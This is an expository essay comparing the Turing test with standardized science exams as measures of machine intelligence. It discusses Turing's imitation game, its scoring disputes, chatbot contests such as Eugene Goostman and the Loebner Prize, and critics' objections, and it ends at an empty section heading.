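# Science and mathematics exams as a measure of machine intelligence, compared with the Turing test

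## The imitation game and the standardized exam

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with hidden partners and has to say which is the human. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as "the imitation game", a way of judging whether a machine can think, and it became the best-known test of machine intelligence. In the mid-2010s, a group of AI researchers suggested a more ordinary measure, the graded exams that children take at school, above all in science and mathematics.

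Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, have since passed short Turing tests, and they correctly answer almost every question on many school exams. What these results show about the models depends on what the two tests measure. That depends on the tests' rules, which popular accounts often get wrong.

### The game of 1950

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, begins with a guessing game that involves only people. A man and a woman sit in one room, and an interrogator of either sex sits in another, knowing them only as X and Y. The interrogator questions them both and must then say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly, so if asked about the length of his hair, he may describe a woman's haircut. The woman tries to help the interrogator. Her best strategy is probably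 to tell the truth, but insisting that she is the woman doesn't help, since the man can say the same. The players type their answers, ideally over a teleprinter (a device that sends typed text along a wire), so that their voices don't give them away.

A machine then takes the man's place. Turing asks whether the interrogator will decide wrongly as often as when the game was between the man and the woman, and he substitutes that question for "Can machines think?"

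Some commentators have inferred that the machine must pretend to be a woman. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, thinks this unlikely, because Turing gives the other hidden part to a man later in the same article, and in 1952 Turing spoke of a machine pretending to be a man. On the usual reading, the machine poses as a human while a real human tries to expose it. The interrogator questions both of these hidden players, whom Turing called "witnesses" in passing.

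The interrogator may raise any subject but can't demand a physical demonstration. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a chess problem and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The imagined witness declines to write the sonnet. It takes about thirty seconds to add the numbers and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't mention the error, but it fits the rules, since the machine may use any trick that makes it look human. It may deny being a computer, as Copeland notes, or pause for a long time before making a plausible mistake.

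### One witness or two

Turing described the game on three occasions, and the versions differ. In the earliest, from 1948, the judge only plays chess, once against a human and once against a "paper machine", a person who works through a chess program by hand. Turing said he had tried something like it, and the judge may find it quite hard to tell the two apart.

The last version dates from a BBC radio discussion in January 1952. In the transcript, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952), a jury replaces the lone interrogator and questions one witness at a time. The jury must judge "quite a number of times", and sometimes the witness is a man. The machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jury, though Turing gave no figure. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot reports in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that Turing worried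 jurors might say "machine" every time, without proper thought, to avoid the embarrassment of being fooled.

That worry points to a difference between the two-party and three-party games. In the three-party game, the interrogator questions two witnesses and must name one of them as the human, however suspicious or trusting the interrogator is. The natural score is the machine's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picks it as the human, and random guessing would give 50%. In the two-party game, there is only one witness, so a juror can call every witness a machine, or every witness a person. This makes a two-party result hard to interpret without knowing how often jurors judge the human witnesses to be human. Suppose they judge a program to be human in half of its conversations. The program has done very well if the figure for real people is 55%, but badly if it is 95%.

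Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, complains that commentators often retell the 1950 game as if it had only one witness. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, consider the three-party game more demanding than the one-witness version, and the only form for which Turing supplied a benchmark.

### A forecast, not a pass mark

In the most quoted sentence of his article, Turing predicted that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He supposed that they would need storage for about a billion binary digits (125 megabytes), about six thousand times the capacity of the Manchester machine he was then using.

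Turing's forecast implies that the machine would win at least 30% of the time. At 30%, interrogators would still do clearly better than chance, so the machine would be a good impostor but not an indistinguishable one. Turing never says that such a machine would pass the test. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Graham Oppy and David Dowe insist on separating the test from the prediction, because the percentage, the time allowed and the number of exchanges are all adjustable in the test, while the prediction fixes the first two. Turing never set a duration for the game or said how many games a machine should play.

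Turing's later remarks make it even harder to read his forecast as a pass mark. *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, by Proudfoot in IEEE Spectrum, reports that he said in the 1952 broadcast that it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. He is therefore very unlikely to have thought that the modest success he expected by 2000 would settle the matter.

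In June 2014, the organizers of a University of Reading contest announced that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy and fooled 33% of the judges in five-minute conversations. Temtsin and colleagues trace the announcement to a misreading of Turing's forecast as a scoring rule.

Researchers disagree about the right scoring rule. Some experimenters use a simple one, under which the machine must win at least half of its games. Copeland holds that the machine's results should be compared with those from the game between the man and the woman. If men fool interrogators in, say, 35% of those games, the machine must fool them in at least 35% of its own. Turing's text supports this reading better, since it follows the literal wording of his replacement question. It also measures the machine against how often a person manages a comparable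 deception over the same typed channel. However, it requires a second experiment, which few researchers have run.

### Exams, items and scores

In a standardized exam, all takers work under the same conditions and examiners mark by fixed rules. Everyone gets the same time and permitted aids, and either the same questions or sets matched for difficulty. These controls are meant to ensure that differences in scores come from differences between the takers, not from differences in marking or time. In the imitation game, by contrast, every conversation is different, and a machine's result depends on the interrogator.

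The unit of an exam is the item, a single question with its marking rule. *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge* (Schoenick, Clark and colleagues, 2016) gives two examples of the kind set for American eighth-graders, who are about thirteen. One is the number of chromosomes in a human body cell, with 23, 32, 46 and 64 as the options. Anyone who knows the fact, or can look it up, can answer correctly. The other is how city administrators can encourage people to save energy, with the options of lowering parking fees, building larger parking lots, making gasoline cheaper, or making buses and subways cheaper. To answer it, the test-taker has to see that cheap public transport draws people out of their cars and that fewer car journeys burn less fuel. Each item is worth one mark, though the two seem to require quite different abilities.

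A percentage on such an exam means little without a comparison. The lowest comparison is the chance score, the score expected from random guessing, which is 25% when each item has four options. On a hundred such items, a pure guesser will score between 17 and 33 about 95% of the time. Guessing also inflates higher scores. If a taker knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, the expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 60% then corresponds to knowing about 47% of the answers, and a score of 40% to knowing just 20%. The formula is rough because a taker with partial knowledge can rule out an option or two before guessing.

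The other comparison is with people who take the exam. Examiners may rank a score among those of a reference group, so that a pupil at the 80th percentile has done better than about 80% of that group. Or they may compare it with a pass mark, which they set by deciding what a competent pupil should be able to answer. In both cases they have people in mind, usually people of a certain age who have taken the relevant classes for a year or more.

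Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of a given ability. For example, if a patient reads the bottom row of an optician's letter chart from the right distance, the optician can ordinarily infer good eyesight. But if the patient memorized the row in the waiting room, a perfect score is no longer evidence of good eyesight. Validity is therefore a property of how a score is interpreted for a certain kind of taker, not of the test itself. An exam may have excellent validity for schoolchildren while its validity for another kind of taker is unknown. A win rate in the imitation game is also a score, so reading it as a measure of thinking requires evidence too.

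### The search for a replacement

The Goostman announcement helped turn long-standing irritation with the Turing test into a plan to replace it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist then at New York University, called the program's performance "a parlor trick" in an interview with the journalist Jia You (2015) for *Science*. Marcus joined the computer scientists Francesca Rossi and Manuela Veloso in looking for a better test. At first they wanted a single replacement, Marcus recalled in *Scientific American*, but they soon decided on several tests, reasoning that no single event measures athletic ability either.

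In January 2015, some fifty researchers met at a workshop in Austin, Texas, for a project officially called the Turing Championship. Vice's report *The Plan to Replace the Turing Test with a Turing Olympics* gave it the nickname that stuck. In one proposed event, a robot would assemble flat-pack furniture from the printed instructions. In another, a program would watch an unfamiliar video and answer questions about it. A third, the Winograd Schema Challenge, used sentences such as one about a trophy that doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the program had to work out what "it" is. The organizers planned to cut the list to between three and five competitions and hold the first in 2016.

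The Spring 2016 issue of AI Magazine collected the proposals. Its editorial, *Beyond the Turing Test* (Marcus, Rossi and Veloso, 2016), described Turing's test as a landmark that had become a distraction, and as highly "gameable" in the form people usually ran. The first article after it, *My Computer Is an Honor Student* (Clark and Etzioni, 2016), argued that standardized tests should be a key component of any future battery of tests for AI. Clark and Etzioni both worked at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, where Oren Etzioni was chief executive. MIT Technology Review (2015) had already reported that Etzioni was training a program called Aristo for New York State's Regents science exams and urging other researchers to adopt such exams as their measure of progress.

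The Turing test and the science exam were designed for different purposes. Turing wanted a question that could replace "Can machines think?", and Schoenick and colleagues concede that he didn't design his game as a challenge to drive research forward. They wanted such a challenge, and they say that a science exam is not a full test of machine intelligence. The imitation game may give engineers poor guidance and could still serve as a criterion of thinking. But people cite results from both tests as evidence of how intelligent machines are, and it is fair to compare the tests on that basis.

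One of the three questions that divide the sides is whether a machine can pass a test without having the ability it is meant to measure. Goostman's admirers and critics argued about this, since a program that dodges questions by posing as a boy with imperfect English may fool a judge without understanding anything. The same doubt applies to exams, because a program might find the right option by a shortcut that doesn't use the ability the item is meant to test.

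Schoenick and colleagues object that the Turing test, as originally conceived, doesn't show degrees of progress because it yields only a pass or a fail, whereas an exam score can rise from year to year. Defenders of the imitation game can answer that a machine's win rate is also a number, and that the choice of human witness makes the game harder or easier.

The last question is whether a score means the same for a machine as for a person. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, raised it in the same issue that carried the exam proposal. In *How to Write Science Questions that Are Easy for People*, Davis (2016) argues that examiners write questions that are hard for people, so they often leave out things that people find easy and computers find hard. A child who does well on a science exam almost certainly knows what happens when someone tips over a glass of water, so examiners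 don't ask, but somebody would have to check whether a machine knows it too.

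## The case for testing intelligence by conversation

The case for testing machines by conversation rests mostly on the freedom of an interrogator in the imitation game to ask about things examiners may never ask, such as what happens when someone tips over a glass of water. The idea behind it is older than computers. Descartes held in 1637 that no machine could arrange words so as to answer sensibly whatever people said in its presence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy infers that he would have accepted Turing's game as a good test of that conviction.

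### Turing's reasons for the game

Turing proposed the game to replace the question of whether machines can think with one that an experiment could settle. He rejected the more obvious method of defining "machine" and "think" by how people normally use the words, because an opinion survey, "such as a Gallup poll", could then answer the question, which he found absurd.

Turing's replacement for the question "Can machines think?" is useful only if it keeps what was worth asking, and he relied on typed conversation to do this. Typing draws "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man". In his examples, a machine should not be penalized for failing to shine in a beauty contest, nor a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The questions and answers can still deal with "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour".

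According to Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, Turing was content with chess as a first testbed until the second half of 1949, when the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi objected. They thought chess unimpressive because it follows fixed rules, and they demanded mastery of language. On this account, Turing adopted conversation as a concession, letting his opponents name the ability they thought no machine could have. Gonçalves uses this history against critics who now say that conversation never needed intelligence. He sees their view as an example of the "AI effect", the habit of deciding that a task didn't require intelligence once a machine can do it. That description fits the critics of 1949 better than later ones, who may simply have learned that fluent language requires less intelligence than people used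 to suppose.

### The sonnet and the oral exam

In a lecture that year, Jefferson said he wouldn't agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine wrote a sonnet or a concerto out of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that this standard, taken strictly, would leave each of us in doubt about everyone else, because nobody can feel another person's thoughts. In practice, he said, we follow the "polite convention that everyone thinks". He described the viva voce, or oral exam, as the imitation game without the human rival, and said it was often used to discover whether someone really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

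In Turing's example, the witness has written a sonnet that opens with Shakespeare's line about comparing someone to a summer's day. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness says that it wouldn't scan. A program that counts syllables could have said that, so the interrogator suggests "a winter's day", which does scan. The witness answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The interrogator then tries to catch the witness out by asking whether Mr Pickwick, the genial hero of Dickens's first novel, reminds the witness of Christmas. The witness says that he does, in a way. The interrogator points out that Christmas is a winter's day and says that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison. The witness replies that "a winter's day" means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas.

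The interrogator speaks only four times, yet the witness has to deal with metre, the associations of a season, a character in a novel and how a general phrase allows for exceptions. The last two questions arise from the witness's second answer. A candidate who had memorized a commentary on the poem might manage the first reply but would probably fail by the third. Turing thought that if a machine could sustain answers like these, Jefferson would no longer dismiss it as "an easy contrivance", a phrase Turing took to cover things like playing a recording of someone reading a sonnet.

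The invented dialogue illustrates what a convincing performance would look like, but leaves open what a machine would need to produce one. Turing didn't deny that consciousness is mysterious, but he doubted that anyone had to solve that mystery before answering his question. He defended the game by likening it to an exam. In this respect, the dispute between the imitation game and the standardized exam is about whether to examine orally or in writing.

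### Choosing the next question

Examiners write the questions for a written exam before they see any answers, while an interrogator can base each question on the answers so far and probe whatever looks weakest. For example, if an exam asks how many chromosomes a human body cell has, a candidate who ticks 46 gets the mark. An interrogator who hears "46" can get a better idea of how well the candidate understands the answer by asking how many a sperm cell has (23), why the number has to halve, and what would happen over several generations if it didn't.

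Open questioning also makes it hopeless to prepare answers one by one. If an interrogator has a thousand sensible things to say at each turn, ten turns allow 10³⁰ different lines of questioning, while anyone who gets a hundred-item exam in advance needs to prepare only a hundred answers. A machine might still cope without thinking by using some general trick, such as changing the subject whenever a question is hard. But an interrogator who suspects that trick can keep returning to the same question.

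Defenders of the game disagree about how far the interrogator may go. Copeland says that the questions may be as penetrating and wide-ranging as the interrogator likes. Proudfoot, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, holds that the test excludes the tricky questions that computer scientists use to unmask chatbots. One of her examples is to state that John Wilkes Booth shot Lincoln because "he" was defenseless, then ask who was defenseless. In the 1950 article, Turing clearly forbade only demands for practical demonstrations, which supports Copeland's view. If Proudfoot is right, the interrogator loses some of the best ways to probe a suspected weakness, and the game loses part of its advantage over an exam.

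A reader's comment on *The Flawed Turing Test*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a different reason for doubting that a conventional exam could settle the argument. If a computer got high marks in something like a university exam, sceptics would say that its programmers had hired experts in the subject and built "a brittle facade of apparent knowledge". If it got low marks, enthusiasts wouldn't accept the result either. In the imitation game, a sceptic can be the interrogator and choose the questions, so it is hard for them to complain about the choice afterwards.

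### Why a narrow trick should fail

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1985), in *Can Machines Think?*, argued that people misjudge the size of the task "by orders of magnitude". He explained the Turing test's power by proposing a test for great cities: on a randomly chosen day, you can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat quenelles (a kind of French fish dumpling) for lunch. A city that offers all of this on any given day almost certainly has much else that nobody checked, even though dumplings don't make a city great. In the same way, a witness who holds up under hard questioning must have many abilities that the interrogator never examined one by one, including some that people use too easily to notice.

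Dennett knew that a town could pass his test for a great city without being one. The boosters of a small town could fly in musicians and rent a Rembrandt for the day, so the test is reliable only as long as nobody has much reason to cheat.

Dennett also attached conditions to his defence of Turing. In a passage that Firschein (1986), in *Turing Tests*, copied out for a mailing list, Dennett says that Turing designed the game as a "philosophical conversation-stopper", not as a tool for confirming theories in psychology. Firschein also reports his conclusions that the unrestricted test is "plenty strong if well used" and that weakened versions of it are everywhere. Dennett's argument therefore supports a demanding interrogation, but offers little support for five minutes of small talk. In the later essay *Turing's Brainchild*, he compares the test to the net on a basketball hoop, which turns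 "delicate and unreliable judgments into indisputable results". The comparison suits a single game with a plain result, but Turing did not settle how long to play or how to count the points, as basketball players have.

Gonçalves would disqualify the rented Rembrandt, because on his reading a machine is eligible only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass. He cites a 1951 lecture in which Turing warned against arranging a learning machine's experiences so that it automatically took on a form its teachers had planned, which Turing called "a gross form of cheating". However, Turing also expected a machine programmed for the game to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, which is hard to reconcile with such a ban. If Gonçalves is right, somebody has to find out how the machine's makers built and trained it, as well as converse with it.

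The psychologist Robert French (2000) argued in *Peeking behind the screen* that no computer could pass a rigorous Turing test unless it had experienced the world as people have. The interrogator would ask "subcognitive" questions, which draw on associations that people build up over a lifetime without noticing. For example, they might ask how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal. Most people can tell at once that it's a terrible name, though they may struggle to say why. French thought such questions could even expose physical differences between the person and the computer being questioned.

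Language models cast doubt on this claim. They have never eaten breakfast, but they were trained on an enormous amount of writing about it. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports that some models, when suitably prompted, won at least half of their games. Those conversations were short, though, and much less rigorous than the questioning French had in mind.

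### What a win would mean

Turing offered a "criterion" for thinking, and in the 1952 broadcast he said he didn't want to give a definition. Copeland finds no support in Turing's writings for the common claim that he defined thinking as success in the game. Copeland takes success in the game to be arguably sufficient for thinking but not necessary, just as someone who breathes spontaneously is alive, but someone on a ventilator may be alive too.

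A machine may fail the test and still be intelligent. Turing made this point by imagining the game in reverse. A man who pretended to be a machine would give himself away at once by being slow and inaccurate at arithmetic, and a machine might likewise think very differently from us. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but said that it needn't trouble us if a machine does play the game well. It is still a problem for anyone who wants to use low win rates as a scale of intelligence. A machine that wins 20% of its games isn't necessarily less intelligent than one that wins 40%, because it may only be worse at hiding that it is a machine.

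Copeland also limits the claim that a machine thinks if it plays the imitation game well. He argues that Turing needed this to be true only in the actual world, of machines that somebody could build, and not of every machine a philosopher can imagine.

Accounts differ on why a win in Turing's game should count for so much. On the behaviourist reading, thinking is nothing more than behaving as if you think. The philosopher James Moor proposed instead that a win in a rigorous game is good evidence of intelligence, and that we could reconsider the conclusion if the machine did badly later. Proudfoot rejects both readings. In *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, she asks why Turing would hide the players and have the machine deceive anyone if behaviour were all that mattered. He could "simply give the computer a set of cognitive tasks", which would be more or less an exam.

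Proudfoot's own reading starts from Turing's 1948 report, where he calls intelligence an "emotional concept" and writes that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. She takes him to mean that intelligence is partly a matter of how we respond. Some philosophers think of colour this way, holding that to be red is to look red to normal people in normal light. On Proudfoot's reading, a real computer thinks if an average interrogator, free to raise almost any subject, finds that it appears intelligent in the game.

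One objection is that people are too ready to see minds in machines. Proudfoot answers that the three-party game guards against this, since a general readiness to see minds should help both witnesses equally. That seems right about a general bias, but the game doesn't guard against a bias towards a particular style. If interrogators take bad spelling as a sign of humanity, a machine that misspells words gains an advantage over a human who spells correctly.

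Scholars also disagree about what Turing meant in 1948. Peter Millican reads the passage as a warning about prejudice, and Gonçalves cites it to show that Turing knew how easily people imagine intelligence. Moor's reading is the most useful for a comparison with exams, whether or not it was Turing's. It treats both a win and an exam score as evidence, so one can ask how valid each is. On Proudfoot's reading, no exam score could replace the game, because our response to the machine is part of what makes it intelligent. But an engineer would then learn little from a win about the abilities that produced it.

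### The case since language models

More recent arguments for interactive testing are less ambitious than Turing's. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) grants that a fixed set of questions lets researchers compare models under the same conditions. But as models and their training data grow, test questions or answers are more likely to appear in the training data (contamination), and models are more likely to fit one benchmark too closely. An interrogator who bases each question on the last answer is much harder to prepare for, which gives even researchers who like exams a reason to add an interactive test.

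This argument supports interactive tests in general, but it doesn't show that the machine should have to imitate a human. Some of the interactive tests researchers have built are puzzles in which a model has to gather information over several turns, and nobody has to judge whether it seems human. Turing's oral exam doesn't need a human rival either. Anyone defending the imitation game in particular has to explain what the pretence adds.

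One argument for testing by conversation is that an interrogator can compare the machine's replies with a person's. This provides a standard where a marking rule would be very hard to write, as it would be for replies about Mr Pickwick. Another is that the Turing test, unlike a science exam, directly measures whether a machine can pass for a person. Whether or not the machine thinks, this matters to anyone who receives messages from strangers, some of whom may be running a fraud.

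In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) want to keep the Turing test and make it harder. They suggest longer conversations, expert interrogators, internet access for both witnesses, practical tasks such as building a website, and payment for correct identifications. In their experiments, a language model that passed a simple version of the test failed a more demanding one. If a machine remained indistinguishable from a person across many long and varied interactions, they would consider that robust evidence of human-level intelligence, at least in the virtual world.

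Using expert interrogators would depart from Turing's proposal, which called for average ones. Gonçalves thinks Turing had a good reason, since experts who can explain how a machine works are inclined to deny that it is intelligent. But Dennett's argument depends on an interrogator who knows how to press a witness, and an average person with five minutes may not. The choice of human witness matters just as much. If the human witness is a professional programmer and the interrogator sets programming tasks, the machine has to match a professional's work, and the game becomes close to a practical exam with a human candidate for comparison.

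## Objections to the Turing test and the replies to them

Some objections to the Turing test concern how people have run it, and a better contest might answer them. Others would apply however rigorous the questioning was. Researchers who prefer exams have used both kinds of objection, but exams avoid only some of them.

### Tricks that fool judges

In the mid-1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by looking for key words. As the philosopher Ned Block explains in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), it ranked "father" above "everybody", so anyone who typed that their father was afraid of everybody would get a stock reply about fathers, such as a question about what else came to mind when they thought of him. Weizenbaum's secretary still asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program privately.

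A program using similar tricks won the first Loebner Prize contest, held at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991. One of the referees, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber, described the contest in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). Ten judges typed to eight hidden partners, six programs and two people, for about seven minutes each. Each judge ranked the eight from least to most human, then drew a line between those they took for computers and those they took for people. On average, both people ranked above every program, but five judges took the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, for a person.

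Each partner had a declared topic, and Weintraub had chosen "whimsical conversation" for his program. When it ignored a question or garbled the judge's words, the reply seemed to be part of the whimsy. Shieber calls this "PARRY's finesse", after an earlier program that simulated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read PARRY's transcripts did no better than chance at telling it from real patients, who also change the subject and ignore questions. Weizenbaum parodied that experiment by describing a "model" of a patient who never responds, which could be implemented with only a typewriter.

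Eugene Goostman's persona, a Ukrainian boy, gave it a similar excuse. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked the program how many legs a camel has, it said between two and four, perhaps three, and then asked about his job. Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* reports that the program convinced 10 of the 30 judges in 2014. That is a smaller share than Weintraub's program convinced in 1991.

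Defenders can reply that these contests left out much of what makes the game hard. The Boston judges had to keep to the topic and avoid "trickery or guile". When Shieber asked Weintraub how he would unmask his own program, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, and then asking the same question several times, both of which broke the rules. The organizers dropped the restrictions in 1995. The Goostman contest allowed any topic but limited each conversation to five minutes.

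Requiring the machine to pass as a member of the interrogator's own culture would also have removed Goostman's excuse of poor English. French assumes this arrangement in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), with a human witness from the same culture. The interrogator can then conclude that a witness who pleads poor English is the machine.

So the contests show that tricks can beat a short or restricted test, but not that they can beat a long, unrestricted interrogation by someone who knows them. Shieber's more general objection is harder to answer. He argued that any behavioural test narrow enough for the technology of the day would reward tricks. He imagined an annual prize, founded in 1492, for the highest human-powered flight. A man with springs on his shoes wins the first contest, and twenty-five years later everyone is still building bigger springs.

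A school exam is also a narrow behavioural test. In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, Turney (2001) reports that his program scored 74% on 80 synonym questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language, compared with an average of 64.5% for a large sample of applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries. The program chose "imposed" as the synonym of "levied" because web pages containing "imposed" were about 56 times as likely to have "levied" nearby as pages containing the next-best option, "believed". It outscored the average applicant by counting how often words appeared near each other, so its score did not show that it had the English needed for college. Exams therefore share the weakness that critics found in the Loebner Prize.

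### Unstated rules

Schoenick and colleagues complain that the Turing test is poorly defined. They ask who the judge should be, since a computer scientist probably knows which questions would expose a machine and a randomly chosen person may not. They also ask what limits apply to the conversation and what guidance the judges receive. Turing specified an average interrogator but left most of the other details open.

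The details of a Turing test can be awkward to specify. The Loebner committee explained its ban on trickery by considering whether you might ask a stranger sitting next to you on a plane the same question. You might naturally ask whether Washington has any zoos, but not whether it is bigger than a breadbasket. If someone asked whether the zoo had many marmosets, the referees had to consider whether the topic was still Washington or had become marmosets.

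What judges accept as human also changes over time. ELIZA's conversation once struck some people as quite human, but Hayes and Ford (1995) report in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* that judges identified many Loebner programs at the first hint of a resemblance to it. Judges can also expect too little of people. In Boston, three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, who was answering questions about Shakespeare, for a computer. At least one thought that no human "would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

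An experimenter can answer much of this by fixing the rules in advance and publishing them. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, adds that Turing's average interrogator should be a jury whose combined verdict represents normal judgement. Using many judges evens out their individual quirks, but not the expectations they share. *Cultural Competence in Context*, a 2026 study in which a language model passed a Turing test in Finnish, concedes that outcomes "are not properties of models alone". A machine's win rate with one set of judges and rules may not hold for another.

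The objection still holds when different judges test different machines. If one machine wins 40% of its games in Boston and another wins 45% in Helsinki, nobody can tell which imitates a person better until both face the same judges. Schoenick and colleagues accept that researchers could devise a numerical score for the Turing test, but doubt that others could reliably reproduce it. Exams largely avoid this problem because two machines can take the same exam years apart and an examiner can mark both with the same answer key.

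### Pass or fail

Others share Schoenick and colleagues' complaint that the test yields only a pass or a fail. In *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, Blay Whitby objects that an all-or-nothing test doesn't show what partial success would look like. French points out that we ordinarily think of intelligence as a matter of degree. A sparrow has more of it than a spider, and an eight-year-old child has more than a monkey, but all four would fail the test.

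Reporting a win rate partly answers these objections. Hayes and Ford insist that the game can test only for complete success, yet they describe Turing's proposal as using an average score over many conversations. Anyone who turns that average into a pass or a fail has to add their own cut-off. At a contest in 2012, Goostman convinced 29% of the judges, just under the 30% that its promoters later treated as a pass mark. It did slightly better in 2014, but with only thirty judges, chance could easily account for the difference.

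Hayes and Ford give a better reason to doubt that win rates show progress. They observe that a man who seemed unfeminine in a tenth of what he said would almost always lose the original game. Suppose a machine gives twenty answers, the interrogator notices every slip, and a machine with no slips wins half the time. If each answer has a 30% chance of containing a slip, the machine will win fewer than one game in a thousand. At 10% it will win about 6% of its games, and at 1% about 41%. On an exam, cutting the error rate from 30% to 10% would raise the score from 70% to 90%. Real interrogators miss slips and suspect innocent remarks, so the figures are only illustrative, but they show how a win rate can stay close to zero through years of improvement and then rise quickly.

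Hayes and Ford also compare the test to an experiment that succeeds by finding no difference, a design that psychology students learn to avoid. If the interrogator can't tell the machine from the person, either there was no relevant difference to find or the interrogator didn't ask the right questions.

Statistics can partly address the problem that a machine may pass the Turing test only because the interrogators failed to notice a difference. An experimenter can decide beforehand how close to 50% the win rate must be, and about 400 games are enough to estimate it to within five percentage points. Including a weak program also helps check that the interrogators can catch an obvious impostor. However, even a thousand games won't reveal a difference that none of the interrogators knows how to look for. Exams have a clear advantage here because a correct answer is positive evidence that doesn't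 depend on anyone failing to notice a difference, although the machine may have reached it by a shortcut.

### Rewards for hiding ability

The total in Turing's sample sum, 105621, is wrong because the one was not carried from the tens to the hundreds. An examiner would give it no marks, but it is an excellent answer in the imitation game because it is slow and wrong in the way a person's answer might be. Giving the correct total, 105721, instantly would be much more suspicious.

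The game can therefore penalize a machine for being good at something. *Learning to Play*, a 2026 text on games and machine learning, makes the more general point that people sometimes behave unintelligently and that not all intelligent behaviour is humanlike. Hayes and Ford conclude that passing would take "an artificial con artist". They mention a program that won the Loebner Prize and sometimes mistyped a word, then backspaced and corrected it at the speed of a human typist.

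One possible reply is that this kind of deception requires knowledge. A machine must know how people add to make a convincing mistake, since a random wrong total would look odd. Kabbach goes further and thinks the test is partly meant to check for such mistakes, because he reads Turing as interested in normal human intelligence. He expected language models to fail because their makers aim for exceptional performance, but some have since passed short versions of the test.

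Gonçalves blames Weizenbaum's later reinterpretation of the test for most of the standard criticisms, including the charge that it encourages people to build deceptive machines. That may be fair to Turing's wider aims, but the delayed wrong answer comes from Turing's own article. The charge of deception seems right if the aim is to measure what a machine can do. Knowing what mistakes people make is a real ability, but most people who ask whether a machine can do arithmetic want to know whether it gets the right total. Exams avoid this objection because a correct answer never loses marks. A machine could still fail an exam on purpose, but that would lower its score.

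### Likeness to people

Hayes and Ford compare the effort to hide a machine's inhuman talents to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. Early designers had good reason to copy birds, since they had no other example of flight and didn't know which features mattered. But the Wright brothers succeeded by treating lift, stability and control as separate problems and solving each by whatever means worked. An aeroplane can fly faster than any bird but would fail a test that required it to be indistinguishable from one.

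French tells a similar story about an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there can't agree on a definition of flight, so they watch a gull and a machine on separate radar screens and count the machine as flying only if they can never tell the two apart. Their test correctly excludes pebbles and soap bubbles, but it wrongly excludes helicopters, bats and albatrosses too.

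French accepts Turing's claim that anything that passed the test would be intelligent, but he objects that subcognitive questions would expose intelligent machines too. People recognize "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread" than if they have just seen "dog". The interrogator could measure such differences in a group of volunteers the day before, give both witnesses the same task, and pick the one whose times were closer to the volunteers' average. The interrogator could also ask the witnesses to rate dry leaves as hiding places on a ten-point scale. No definition of dry leaves mentions hiding, but anyone who has jumped into a pile of them will see the connection. Even a being exactly like us except for having eyes on its knees would give itself away, because its associations with bicycles, long trousers and crowded hallways would differ from ours.

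Turney tried to answer questions of this kind from text alone, using a search engine that indexed about 350 million web pages. One of French's examples was to rate "Flugly" as a name for a glamorous actress, an accountant in a comic film and a teddy bear. Turney counted words beginning with "Flu" near "actress", "accountant" and "bear" in pages that also contained a suitable context word, then converted the results to a ten-point scale. The teddy bear scored 10, the accountant 2 and the actress 1, the same order as French's. But the actress's score came from a single page about a milk-advertising campaign, in which the matching word was "Fluid".

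In *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, French responded that the method failed even on simple examples because it couldn't consider context or how concepts relate. That was a fair criticism of Turney's program, and Turney also had to turn each question into a search himself. Language models have since weakened French's claim far more than Turney's program did.

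Turney agreed with French, however, that the test requires too much similarity to people and that a truly alien intelligence would fail it. This part of the objection holds, but it affects only how we should interpret a failure.

Turney was later one of Schoenick's co-authors on the science exam challenge. A machine can answer a science question without resembling a pupil, so an exam is closer to a test of how far an aeroplane can fly than to the gull test. But exams have a human bias too because, as Davis pointed out, examiners write them with people in mind.

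### Good answers without understanding

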